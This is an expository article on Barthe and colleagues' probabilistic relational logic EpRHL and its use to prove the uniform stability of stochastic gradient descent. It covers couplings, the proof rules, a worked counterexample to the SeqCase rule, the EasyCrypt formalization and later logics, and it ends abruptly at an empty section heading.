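# Gilles Barthe and colleagues on expected sensitivity and the verified stability of stochastic gradient descent

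## What does it mean for a training algorithm to be stable, and why prove it about a program?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a machine-learning model to data by repeatedly picking a training example at random and adjusting the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the error on that example. Because the choice is random, two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters. In *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2018) gave a logic (a set of proof rules) for showing that a randomized program's output changes little, on average, when its input changes a little. Their main example is a proof that replacing one training example with another barely changes the expected error of a model trained by SGD. They built a prototype of the logic in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for randomized programs, and used it to check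 one version of the SGD proof by computer.

### Training on examples

An example z might be an email labeled "spam" or "not spam". A training set S is a list of n such examples, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from one unknown source. The model is a list of d real numbers, the parameters w. A loss function ℓ(z, w) measures the error of the model with parameters w on z, from 0 (no error) to 1.

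The goal of training is a low expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute this expected loss because the source is unknown, so training algorithms try to reduce the average loss over the n training examples instead. The two losses can differ greatly. For example, a spam filter that stores its training emails with their labels and guesses at random on everything else has zero average loss on the training set but does no better than chance on new mail. This is overfitting, and the difference between the loss on the training set and the expected loss on new data is the generalization gap.

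SGD tries to bring down the training loss one random example at a time. Barthe and colleagues, who call it the Stochastic Gradient Method, write it as a seven-line program:

```
w ← w₀;
t ← 0;
while t < T do
    i ←$ [n];
    g ← ∇ℓ(S[i], −)(w);
    w ← w − αₜ · g;
    t ← t + 1
```

The first line sets the parameters to a default value w₀, and the second starts a step counter at zero. The `while` line repeats the indented body T times. In each round, `i ←$ [n]` draws an index from 0 to n − 1, each with equal chance. The dollar sign marks a random draw, the only one in the program. The next line computes the gradient g of the loss on example S[i] at the current parameters. A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program therefore moves the parameters in the opposite direction by subtracting g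 times a step size αₜ, which may change from step to step. The last line advances the counter. The value of w after T rounds is the trained model.

For a model with a single parameter w, if w is 0 and the loss on the drawn example is (w − 3)²/2, the gradient is −3. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes w to 0.3.

### Uniform stability

One way to guard against overfitting is to limit how much any single example can matter. Call two training sets adjacent if they have the same size n and differ in exactly one example. A training algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all adjacent training sets S and S′ and every test example z,

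E[ℓ(z, A(S))] − E[ℓ(z, A(S′))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the algorithm's own random choices. Only those choices get averaged. Over the data the condition is worst-case, so it has to hold for the most awkward pair of training sets and the most awkward test example, even one that the source would never produce.

The email-storing filter fails this test. If we replace one of its training emails and test it on the email we removed, its expected loss rises from 0 to 1/2, no matter how many emails it has stored. A small ε rules out such a large change and also bounds the generalization gap, which is why learning theorists care about stability.

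The definition took some years to reach this form. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced uniform stability for deterministic algorithms. Their definition removes a training example, whereas the version above replaces one. If removing an example changes the loss by at most ε, replacing one changes it by at most 2ε, because S and S′ each differ by one removal from the smaller set that lacks the disputed example. Their theory didn't cover algorithms that make random choices, such as those that train a neural network from random initial weights. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended it to these by averaging the loss over the algorithm's internal randomness. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, then combined averaging with replacement. Barthe and colleagues use this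 last version, though they credit the definition to Bousquet and Elisseeff.

An older approach was to judge a learning algorithm by the size of the set of models it could output. Stability depends instead on how the algorithm searches that set. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the case of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new point using the closest stored examples. Its set of possible classifiers is so rich that the size-based theory is not useful here, yet the method is stable (in a weaker sense than the uniform one, averaged over the data) because each stored example affects only the predictions near it. Stability is therefore a property of a procedure, which one can write as a program and reason about line by line.

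### What the loss has to look like

The stability of SGD depends on the shape of the loss. The proofs use the following conditions on ℓ as a function of w, with the example held fixed.

- A loss is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. The loss |w − 3| is 1-Lipschitz. The loss (w − 3)² is not Lipschitz for any L, because it gets steeper without limit.
- A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the parameters move. Here (w − 3)² passes, with β = 2, and |w − 3| fails, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 3.
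- A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Both of these losses are convex. The function sin w is not, although it is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth.

The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)), a common choice for yes-or-no predictions, meets all the conditions, with L = 1 and β = 1/4. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters.

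In their 2018 set-up, Barthe and colleagues declare that losses take values from 0 to 1. A convex function on the whole of d-dimensional space that never exceeds 1 must be constant, so this range excludes every interesting convex loss. Their argument for convex losses never uses the upper limit, so dropping it is enough to repair the statement.

Hardt and colleagues proved by hand that SGD with small enough steps is uniformly stable when the loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth. Their ε grows with the sum of the step sizes and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For losses that are also strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, they showed that a variant of SGD that keeps the parameters inside a bounded region has a bound that does not grow with the number of steps. For non-convex losses, they obtained a bound that shrinks as n grows if the step sizes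 shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by the step number.

### Two runs, compared on average

Stability is a relational property, meaning that it compares two runs of a program, in this case how far apart the results of SGD on S and SGD on S′ are. Many other properties, such as halting or never dividing by zero, concern one run at a time. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, lists several other relational properties, including differential privacy, which requires that a computation on a database give nearly the same distribution of outputs with or without any one person's record.

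Testing cannot establish a property like this, because the claim covers every adjacent pair of training sets and every test example. Even for one fixed pair, the average is over n^T possible sequences of picks. Hsu explains why proofs are also hard. A deterministic program follows a single path on each input, so we can divide the paths into cases and prove each one separately. A randomized program follows many paths on the same input, each with its own probability, and we have to track those probabilities whenever paths split and merge.

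A worst-case bound on the distance between the two results would be simpler because it ignores the probabilities, but a toy calculation shows why it fails for SGD. Suppose there is one parameter, w, and the loss on example z is z·w, with z between −1 and 1, so the gradient is z for every w. Let S and S′ each hold 1,000 numbers and differ in one position, where S has 1 and S′ has −1. Both runs take 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and use the same random indices.

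When the runs draw one of the 999 shared examples, both parameters move by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. When they draw the differing example, one parameter goes down by 0.01 and the other goes up by 0.01, so the gap widens by 0.02. The runs could draw the differing example all 1,000 times, so the worst-case gap is 20. It would still be 20 with a billion examples, because the same draws would still be possible.

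The worst case is also very improbable. With 1,000 examples, the chance that all 1,000 steps pick the differing example is one in 10^3000. On average the runs pick it once in 1,000 steps, so the average gap is 0.02, and with a billion examples it falls to 0.00000002. The average gap shrinks as the dataset grows, as one would hope, but the worst-case gap does not. Ordinary program sensitivity bounds the distance between two outputs in every run. Barthe and colleagues replaced it with expected sensitivity, which bounds the average distance.

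### Couplings

The toy calculation assumed that both runs used the same indices, but two real runs would draw their indices separately. Hsu justifies the assumption by pointing out that a relational property such as stability compares the outputs of two separate runs, and whether it holds does not depend on how their random draws are correlated. Someone writing the proof can therefore choose whichever correlation makes the argument easiest.

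The tool for choosing one is a coupling. Given two probability distributions, a coupling is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes whose two marginals (the distribution of each member of the pair, looked at alone) are the distributions one started with. Two fair coins already have several couplings:

| How the coins are paired | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails | Chance that they disagree |
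|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Coupled to match | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coupled to be opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Each coin comes up heads half the time in every row, but the chance that the two disagree ranges from 0 to 1 across the rows. Independent tosses would make two identical coins look rather different, while the matching pair makes it obvious that they behave alike.

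In SGD, the random index i corresponds to the coin. When the two runs draw the same indices, their parameters stay equal until they reach the changed example, so any later difference is due to that example. Independent draws would generally make the parameters diverge even on identical training sets, which would hide the effect of changing one example.

### Where the work came from

The logic comes from work on cryptography. In 2009 Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin published probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL) for verifying proofs that cryptographic schemes are secure. A judgment in pRHL relates two randomized programs. In 2012 Barthe and other collaborators published apRHL, an approximate version for proving differential privacy.

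Justin Hsu came to this line of work as a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania. The central observation of Hsu's thesis is that pRHL is a logic for constructing couplings, in which a proof describes step by step how to pair the random draws of two programs. The chapter that makes this case draws on a 2015 paper by six people, including all five who wrote the 2018 paper. Barthe hosted Hsu for two summers at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, and in the thesis acknowledgments Hsu calls Barthe a "third, unofficial adviser".

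Barthe was still at IMDEA in January 2018, when he and his colleagues presented the work at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. Their abstract called the new logic ExSeL. Thomas Espitau was at Sorbonne Universités in Paris, Grégoire at Inria in Sophia Antipolis, Hsu at University College London and Pierre-Yves Strub at École Polytechnique. Barthe is now listed as one of six directors of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. On his home page, he also lists a part-time professorship at IMDEA and names machine learning, along with cryptography and differential privacy, as an application of relational verification.

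With pRHL, one can prove that the paired outcomes of two programs always stand in some yes-or-no relation, such as being equal. But the parameters of two SGD runs on adjacent training sets are usually not equal, and one can only hope to show that they are close on average. Barthe and colleagues therefore added distances, which pRHL lacked, and named the resulting logic EpRHL. By their account, the main rules of pRHL are essentially the special case of EpRHL in which every distance is zero.

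## How does pairing two random runs give a bound on their average difference?

Once someone has paired the random draws of two runs, each pair of draws leads to one pair of results, and the distance between those results has an ordinary average. Barthe and colleagues build their definition on this average. Let g be a randomized function, so that g(x) is a distribution over outputs. Choose a distance d between inputs, a distance d′ between outputs, and a function f(z) = az + b with a and b non-negative. Then g is expected f-sensitive if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂, some coupling μ of g(x₁) and g(x₂) satisfies

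E[d′(y₁, y₂)] ≤ f(d(x₁, x₂)),

where E is the average over pairs of outputs (y₁, y₂) drawn from μ. The function f is called a distance transformer, since it turns a bound on the distance before g runs into a bound on the average distance afterwards. A coupling under which the average of d′ is at most some number δ is an expectation coupling for d′ and δ.

Any coupling gives an upper bound on how far apart two distributions are, so one good coupling is enough. For the two fair coins, independent tosses give a bound of 1/2 and matched tosses give a tighter bound of 0. The smallest average difference that any coupling can reach is the Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) distance between the two distributions. Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues later used this distance to measure sensitivity in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019).

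The word "distance" is loose here. Any non-negative function of a pair will do, even one that is not symmetric, and the choice determines what the bound is good for:

- If the outputs are numbers and d′ is |y₁ − y₂|, the average outputs of the two runs differ by at most f(d(x₁, x₂)).
- If d′ is the difference between the losses of two models on a test example z, a bound of ε that holds for adjacent training sets and every z gives ε-uniform stability.
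- If unequal outputs are always at least c apart, the chance that the paired outputs differ is at most the bound divided by c. The probability of any event then changes by no more than that between the two runs.

### Why the bounds compose

Barthe and colleagues prove that if g is expected f-sensitive and h is expected f′-sensitive, then running g and then h on g's output is expected f′∘f-sensitive, where f′∘f means "apply f, then f′".

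The proof builds a coupling in two stages. Draw a middle pair (y₁, y₂) from the coupling for g, then draw the final pair from the coupling that h has for the inputs y₁ and y₂. Each member of the final pair has the distribution that a real run would give it. Write d″ for the distance between final outputs. For a fixed middle pair, its average is at most f′(d′(y₁, y₂)), and averaging over the middle pairs gives

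E[d″] ≤ E[f′(d′)] = f′(E[d′]) ≤ f′(f(d(x₁, x₂))).

The equality in the middle is the reason for restricting f to the form az + b. The average of az + b is a times the average of z, plus b, so averaging before or after applying the function gives the same result. (If a program may run forever, its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the equality becomes ≤.) The argument would fail with f′(z) = z². If the middle distance is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the square of its average is 1, but the average of its square is 2. The last inequality holds because f′ never decreases, which is why a has to be non-negative.

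Functions of this form are also easy to compose. If f(z) = az + b and f′(z) = a′z + b′, then f′(f(z)) = a′az + a′b + b′. In the toy SGD calculation with 1,000 examples, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of widening the gap by 0.02, so its transformer is z + 0.00002. Composing 1,000 of these gives z + 0.02. Both runs start from the same parameters, so z = 0 and the average gap is at most 0.02, as before.

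Suppose instead that the slope is below 1, for example because every step has the transformer z/2. After T steps, the average distance is then at most 1/2^T of what it was, so two runs with different starting points soon become hard to tell apart. Barthe and colleagues compare this to Banach's fixed-point theorem, under which repeatedly applying a map that shrinks distances converges to the same point from any start.

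### Reading a judgment

EpRHL applies the same idea to programs. A judgment has the form

{Φ; d} s₁ ∼f s₂ {Ψ; d′}

where s₁ and s₂ are programs, often the same one twice. Φ and Ψ are yes-or-no relations between two memories, a memory being the values of all of a program's variables at one moment.

The judgment means that if s₁ and s₂ start from any two memories that satisfy Φ, their final memories can be coupled so that every pair that can occur satisfies Ψ and the average of d′ is at most f applied to the starting value of d. For SGD, Φ includes the condition that the training sets are adjacent, and d is the distance between w₁ and w₂, the parameters in the two runs.

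A relation such as "both runs drew the same index" holds for every possible pair, while the distance between the runs only has to be small on average. The proof needs both because the bound on the distance usually depends on the draws having matched.

### The rules

To prove a judgment about a program, one proves judgments about its parts and joins them with rules.

For an ordinary assignment, such as x ← x + 1, one substitutes the new value into the relation and the distance without using probability.

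For a random draw, the person writing the proof supplies a bijection h, a one-to-one matching between the values the first run can draw and those the second can draw. Matched values must be equally likely. Whenever the first run draws v, the second draws h(v). In SGD, h matches each index with itself. For two coins, matching heads with tails gives the "opposite" coupling. The distance before the draw is then the average, over all v, of the distance after the runs draw v and h(v).

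If one command leads from Φ and d to an intermediate relation and distance with transformer f, and the next command leads from there to Ψ and d″ with transformer f′, then the two commands in sequence have the composed transformer f′∘f.

A loop is a sequence of iterations, so its transformer is the composition of one transformer per iteration. These transformers can differ, which matters for SGD because the step size may change over time. The rule requires both loops to run exactly n times, with a counter that falls by one in each iteration.

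The frame rule lets one add to both sides a distance that the program doesn't change. It applies only if f(z) = az with a ≥ 1. If f(z) were z/2, the rule would halve a distance that the program hadn't changed.

The SeqCase rule handles programs whose effect on the distance depends on chance. Suppose a command s comes first, with transformer f₀, and a command s′ follows. After s, several cases are possible, where case i has probability pᵢ and s′ has the transformer fᵢ in that case. SeqCase gives the whole program the transformer

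(p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …) ∘ f₀.

In the toy SGD example, s draws the index without changing the parameters, so f₀(z) = z. The transformer is z + 0.02 if the runs draw the differing example, which happens with probability 1/1,000, and z otherwise. The weighted average is z + 0.00002.

An extension of the logic adds a transitivity rule for distances that count steps, such as the number of places in which two lists differ. A chain of k one-step changes links two inputs at distance k. If any single step moves the output by at most γ on average, joining the couplings along the chain and applying the triangle inequality bounds the average distance between the outputs by kγ. The proof then only has to consider inputs one step apart. Probability theorists call this technique path coupling.

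These rules also apply outside machine learning, for example to a simplified model of evolution. Each generation applies a fixed function to the class frequencies in a population, then draws N new organisms at random from the result. If the function shrinks distances by a factor L < 1, the average distance between two populations after T generations is at most L^T times their initial distance.

The Glauber dynamics randomly samples colorings of a graph in which neighboring vertices have different colors. Each step picks a random vertex and a random color, then recolors the vertex if no neighbor has that color. Barthe and colleagues use the transitivity rule to prove that two runs from different colorings converge exponentially fast if the number of colors is more than twice the largest number of neighbors any vertex has.

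### A counterexample to SeqCase

By the authors' own account, the probabilistic reasoning in EpRHL is confined to the side condition of SeqCase, the one that weights each case by its probability. The rule as printed is too strong, and a three-line program is enough to show it:

```
b ←$ {0, 1};
x ← b · y;
if b = 1 then x ← 2 · x else x ← 0
```

Suppose one run starts with y = 1 and the other with y = 0, so the distance |y₁ − y₂| is 1, and both runs use the same fair bit b. After the second line, x is b in the first run and 0 in the second, so the average of |x₁ − x₂| is 1/2. The first two lines therefore have the transformer f₀(z) = z/2.

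The last line doubles the distance if b is 1 and sets it to 0 if b is 0. Each case has probability 1/2, so the weighted average of the transformers is ½ · 2z + ½ · 0 = z. Composing this with f₀ gives z/2, and by SeqCase the final average distance is at most 1/2.

Following the program by hand gives a different answer.

| Shared bit | Distance before the last line | Effect of the last line | Final distance |
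|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1 | doubles it | 2 |
| b = 0 | 0 | sets it to 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | | 1 |

The bound from SeqCase is false. The second run always ends with x = 0, so the distance between the runs is the first run's x, which averages 1 however the runs are paired.

The mistake is to apply the average transformer to the average distance. The distance doubles only when b is 1, which is exactly when it is already large. The error enters the soundness proof where the average distance within case i is replaced by the average distance over all cases. Here the average is 1 within the case b = 1 but 1/2 overall. Barthe and colleagues' draft of July 2017 has the same rule and the same proof step, and neither version has a side condition that would exclude this program. The soundness theorem, that every provable judgment is true, is therefore false as stated.

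The faulty step is easy to repair, and the paper's main examples don't need it. The proof works if the distance is the same in every coupled pair when the cases split, because the average within each case then equals the overall average. To ensure this, it would be enough to require that the first command not change any variable the distance depends on.

SGD meets this condition. Drawing an index determines the case but does not change the parameters, so the distance between w₁ and w₂ is fixed before the draw. In the Glauber proof, the runs draw a vertex and a color before either coloring changes, when the distance is exactly 1. The population proof uses only ordinary sequencing, which is SeqCase with a single case, so there are no separate cases to confuse.

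The step also causes no problem when all the cases have the same slope, even if the distance varies. In the proof for convex losses, the distance either grows by a fixed amount or does not grow, so both transformers have slope 1. Adding a constant in some cases raises the average distance by that constant times the probability of those cases, whatever the distances were.

### Loops, samples and missing proofs

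Even with SeqCase repaired, EpRHL cannot prove some true bounds. One reason is that its loop rule requires both loops to run the same number of times, fixed in advance. The rule covers SGD with T steps, but not a version that stops when the training loss falls below a threshold, because runs on adjacent training sets may stop at different times. Wang, Fu and colleagues studied random stopping times in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs with Randomized Variable-Dependent Termination Time* (2020).

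The sampling rule is also restrictive because its bijection has to match equally likely values, which is impossible when the two runs draw from distributions with different probabilities. This happens in the evolution example, where two populations with different class frequencies draw their next generations from different distributions. Barthe and colleagues added a special rule for this case, based on the coupling that makes the two draws agree as often as possible.

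The bijection also requires the two programs to make matching draws. *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where they don't. One program draws a pair of random bits in a single step, and the other draws two bits in turn and then pairs them. The programs are equivalent, but pRHL cannot prove it because they make different numbers of draws.

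pRHL is therefore incomplete, meaning that some true judgments have no proof in it, and Avanzini and colleagues write that EpRHL inherits this. Failing to find an EpRHL proof of a bound is thus no evidence that the bound is false.

Their own logic, eRHL, which they presented at POPL in January 2025, removes much of the difficulty. Barthe and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that a yes-or-no relation can be written as a distance, equal to 0 where the relation holds and 1 where it fails. In eRHL, the precondition φ and postcondition ψ can be any functions from pairs of memories to non-negative numbers or infinity, and there is no separate transformer f. The judgment {φ} C ∼ D {ψ} means that some coupling of the outputs of C and D gives ψ an average no greater than the value of φ on the inputs. The sampling rule accepts any coupling, and one-sided rules let one program take a step, or run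 a whole loop, while the other stays where it is.

This also avoids the problem with SeqCase, because it doesn't require averaging the transformers and the distances separately. Before the last line of the three-line program, one can use a quantity that is 2|x₁ − x₂| if b is 1 and 0 if b is 0. Its average over the shared bit is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, which is the right answer.

The basic completeness theorem for eRHL covers pairs of programs that halt with probability 1 and functions ψ that split into a part about the first program's memory and a part about the second's, such as a sum of the two. The average of a sum is the same under every coupling, so pairing the runs independently works as well as any other coupling.

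Most relational properties depend on the coupling. To handle them, Avanzini and colleagues use Strassen's theorem (1965), which replaces the question of whether a suitable coupling exists with a family of inequalities between the probabilities of events in the two programs. These inequalities do split, and in this translated form, every true pRHL judgment about programs that halt with probability 1 has a proof in eRHL. They also prove completeness for program equivalence, differential privacy and total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two programs assign to the same event.

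A distance such as |w₁ − w₂| does not split into two parts, so the basic theorem doesn't apply directly to expected sensitivity. However, Avanzini and colleagues list the Kantorovich distance, which expected sensitivity bounds, among the properties for which eRHL is complete.

Users still have to prove by other means that their programs halt with probability 1. Both EpRHL and eRHL also handle only discrete distributions, which are enough for drawing an index from a list but not for a version of SGD that adds Gaussian noise to each gradient.

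Later work has built on the approach. In *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality*, Barthe, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced a quantitative relational logic for quantum programs. Verified-zkEVM's *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* documents a version of eRHL in a proof library and credits Avanzini and colleagues with the idea of replacing yes-or-no conditions with numbers.

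## How is the stability of SGD proved, and how much of the proof did a computer check?

Barthe and colleagues prove the stability of SGD separately for convex and non-convex losses. Both proofs closely follow the hand proofs by Hardt and colleagues. A computer checked only the proof for convex losses, with some of the calculus taken as axioms. The program is the same in both cases, but without convexity two runs can drift apart even when they draw the same example.

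### Convex losses

The proof compares two runs of SGD, one on each of two adjacent training sets S and S′ of size n. It bounds the average of ‖w₁ − w₂‖, the straight-line distance between the two runs' parameters w₁ and w₂. It assumes that the loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth for every example, and that every step size αₜ lies between 0 and 2/β.

In each round, the proof pairs the random draws so that both runs get the same index. With probability 1/n, this is the position where the training sets differ, and the runs subtract gradients g₁ and g₂ of different examples. An L-Lipschitz loss never has a gradient longer than L, so by the triangle inequality

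‖(w₁ − αₜg₁) − (w₂ − αₜg₂)‖ ≤ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + αₜ‖g₁‖ + αₜ‖g₂‖ ≤ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + 2αₜL.

This allows for the worst case, in which both gradients have length L and point in opposite directions.

Otherwise the runs draw the same example. Their gradients can still differ, because w₁ and w₂ may already differ. Write D for w₁ − w₂ and G for g₁ − g₂. Then

‖D − αₜG‖² = ‖D‖² − 2αₜ⟨G, D⟩ + αₜ²‖G‖²,

where ⟨G, D⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a convex, β-smooth function, ⟨G, D⟩ is at least ‖G‖²/β. Substituting this gives

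‖D − αₜG‖² ≤ ‖D‖² − αₜ(2/β − αₜ)‖G‖² ≤ ‖D‖².

The last inequality holds because αₜ ≤ 2/β, so a shared example never increases the distance between the runs. Longer steps could increase it. For the loss w²/2, which has β = 1, a step of size 3 turns w into −2w and doubles the distance.

The distance transformer is therefore z + 2αₜL with probability 1/n and z otherwise. SeqCase averages these to z + 2αₜL/n. (The error in the printed rule does not affect this step.) The loop rule composes one such transformer per step, which gives z + (2L/n)·Σαₜ. Both runs start from w₀, so z = 0. The loss on any test example changes by at most L times the distance between the parameters, so SGD is ε-uniformly stable with

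ε = (2L²/n) · Σαₜ.

This is exactly the bound that Hardt and colleagues had proved by hand.

### A case small enough to run by hand

Suppose the model has one parameter w and the loss on example z is (w − z)²/2, with w and z between 0 and 1. The training sets are (0, 1) and (0, 0), the step size is 0.5, and both runs start at w = 0.5. The gradient is w − z, so each step moves w halfway towards the example drawn, and w stays between 0 and 1. On that interval L = 1 and β = 1, so the convex bound applies.

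In the first step, the runs draw the shared example 0 with probability 1/2, and both move to 0.25. Otherwise they draw the differing example, and one moves to 0.75 and the other to 0.25. The average distance between the runs is half of 0.5, or 0.25.

Two steps give four equally likely sequences of draws. The final distance is 0 if both draws pick the shared example, 0.5 if only the second picks the differing example, 0.25 if only the first does, and 0.75 if both do. The average distance is 0.375.

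| Steps | True average distance | General convex bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.4995 | 5.0 |

The true average tends to 0.5, while the bound keeps growing and, from the third step on, exceeds 1, the largest distance possible on this interval.

The bound grows because the convex proof shows only that shared steps do not increase the distance. Here they halve it because the loss is strongly convex, with a slope that rises at a rate of 1 everywhere. If the average distance is d before a step, it is d/2 + 0.25 afterwards, so it approaches 0.5 over many steps.

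For strongly convex losses and a constant step size of at most 1/β, Hardt and colleagues prove a bound of 2L²/(γn), where γ is the lowest rate at which the slope rises. In the example, this bound and the matching bound on the distance, 2L/(γn), both equal 1. The distance bound no longer grows with the number of steps, but it is still twice the true limit. The proof allows the differing training example to add 2αL = 1 to the distance, when it adds only 0.5.

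The losses differ by less than the parameters do. On the test example 1, the expected loss tends to 1/6 for the run on (0, 1) and to 1/2 for the run on (0, 0), a difference of 1/3. Barthe and colleagues did not treat strongly convex losses separately, although a transformer with a slope below 1 would express the shrinking.

### Non-convex losses

On a non-convex loss, even a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the two runs. Where the loss is −w²/2, near a local maximum, the gradient is −w, so a step of size α multiplies the distance by 1 + α. In general, β-smoothness limits the factor at step t to 1 + αₜβ. A gap that opens early can therefore grow in every later step.

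To control this growth, Hardt and colleagues require that the step sizes αₜ never increase and that αₜ ≤ σ/t for some constant σ, counting steps from 1. The loss must also lie between 0 and 1. Barthe and colleagues apply this argument to programs by splitting the loop in two at a step t₀.

Before step t₀, the proof tracks only whether the two runs differ, not by how much. The distance here is 1 if w₁ ≠ w₂ and 0 if they are equal. The runs stay equal until they draw the differing example, so each step raises the average distance by at most 1/n. After t₀ steps, the chance that the runs differ is at most t₀/n.

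If the runs are still equal at t₀, the proof bounds the drift in the remaining steps much as before. Averaging over the index gives the transformer

(1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 + αₜβ)) · z + 2αₜL/n.

Composing these for the steps from t₀ to T, with αₜ ≤ σ/t, bounds the average final distance by

(2L/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^q, where q = βσ.

The power comes from multiplying factors of about 1 + q/t, whose product over these steps is roughly (T/t₀)^q.

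If the runs already differ at t₀, the proof uses only the fact that two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. Combining the two possibilities gives

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^q.

SeqCase cannot join the two loops, because its cases depend on one run's memory and the condition w₁ = w₂ depends on both. Barthe and colleagues therefore add a rule called SeqCase-A. They print no soundness proof for it, but the argument is short. The average final difference is at most the probability that w₁ ≠ w₂ times the bound for that case, plus the bound for the case where w₁ = w₂. Both bounds are constants, so SeqCase-A avoids the mistake in SeqCase.

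A later t₀ makes the t₀/n term larger and the drift term smaller. Barthe and colleagues choose the t₀ at which the two are equal, rounded up to a whole number:

t₀ = ⌈(2L²/(β(1 − 1/n)))^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1))⌉, which gives ε = 2t₀/n.

With L = β = σ = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, t₀ is 142, each term is about 0.014 and ε is 0.0284. If the loop were split at t₀ = 1 instead, the drift term alone would be about 2, a useless bound for losses between 0 and 1.

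Hardt and colleagues choose t₀ to (approximately) minimize the sum of the two terms, and their bound is

ε = ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) · (2σL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)).

Both bounds grow with T at the same rate, slower than T itself, and differ only in their constants. For large n, and ignoring the rounding of t₀, the 2018 bound is 2q^(q/(q+1))/(q + 1) times the earlier one. This factor is 1 when q = 1, about 1.06 when q is 2 or 1/2, and about 1.5 when q is 10 or 1/10. It is always less than 2, so balancing the terms instead of minimizing their sum loosens the bound only a little.

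### What EasyCrypt checked

The EasyCrypt proof for convex SGD is about 400 lines long, and about a third of it proves mathematical facts. Barthe and colleagues also formalized their two convergence examples in about 150 lines for the population model and about 550 for the Glauber dynamics.

Barthe and colleagues write in their introduction that they machine-checked their "main examples", but for SGD they checked only the convex version. They proved the non-convex version on paper because the proof requires splitting one loop into two. EasyCrypt already had this transformation, but they had not yet connected it to their prototype. They expected no difficulty in doing so and left it for later. The two later SGD proofs that Barthe co-wrote, described below, also cover only the convex case.

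Even for the convex case, Barthe and colleagues declared a gradient operator and assumed its main properties as axioms, which EasyCrypt accepts without proof, rather than defining gradients from first principles. They treated norms the same way and assumed a small collection of standard facts. The 400 lines therefore show that stability follows from these assumptions by the rules of EpRHL. The proof that those rules are sound is on paper.

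The paper neither lists the axioms nor links to the EasyCrypt files, so a reader cannot tell from it, for example, whether the inequality ⟨G, D⟩ ≥ ‖G‖²/β was an axiom or a lemma. This casts little doubt on the result, because the inequality is a textbook fact. The computer checked the new and more error-prone part of the proof, the reasoning about two random runs.

### A proof that needs only a loop invariant

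Aguirre and colleagues, who include Barthe and Hsu, later found a simpler proof for convex losses. Their calculus works backwards through a program. Given a program c and a quantity E that compares two final memories, it produces a quantity pre(c, E) that depends on the two starting memories. Under some coupling of the two outputs, the average of E is at most pre(c, E). For two commands in sequence, pre(c; c′, E) is pre(c, pre(c′, E)).

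Aguirre and colleagues show that the exact Kantorovich distance, unlike an upper bound on it, does not compose. In their example, one run flips a coin for x and then one for y, while the other flips for y and then for x. Both end with two independent fair coins, so the exact distance between their outputs is 0. But after the first flip, each run has fixed a value that the other must match with its remaining flip. Under the best pairing of those two flips, both matches succeed only half the time. Working one command at a time therefore gives 1/2, which is a valid upper bound but not the exact distance.

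For a loop, the calculus requires an invariant, a quantity whose average does not rise in any iteration. The one for SGD is

I = ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + (2L/n) · (αₜ + αₜ₊₁ + … + α_{T−1})

when both runs have the same step counter t, and infinity when they do not. It adds the current distance to the most that the runs can still drift apart on average.

Checking the invariant means averaging the growth in distance over all n indices. For n − 1 of them the distance does not grow, and for the remaining one it grows by at most 2αₜL. The average growth is therefore at most 2αₜL/n, which is the term that drops out of the sum when t increases. I equals (2L/n)·Σαₜ at the start, where the distance is 0, and equals the distance at the end, where the sum is empty. The expected final distance is therefore at most (2L/n)·Σαₜ, and multiplying this bound by L gives the same ε as before.

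This proof supports the convex result without using the faulty SeqCase rule. Aguirre and colleagues also show how to translate the core rules of EpRHL into their calculus. But they list no implementation among their contributions, and they proved the stability of SGD by hand.

They apply the same method to TD(0), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state. Here the two runs start from different estimates and move closer together. After N rounds, the largest gap between their estimates is on average at most k^N times the initial gap, where k = 1 − α + αγ. The step size is α, and γ, which is below 1, discounts future rewards. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, k is 0.95, and 100 rounds reduce the average gap to at most 0.6% of the initial gap.

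### A proof about Haskell code

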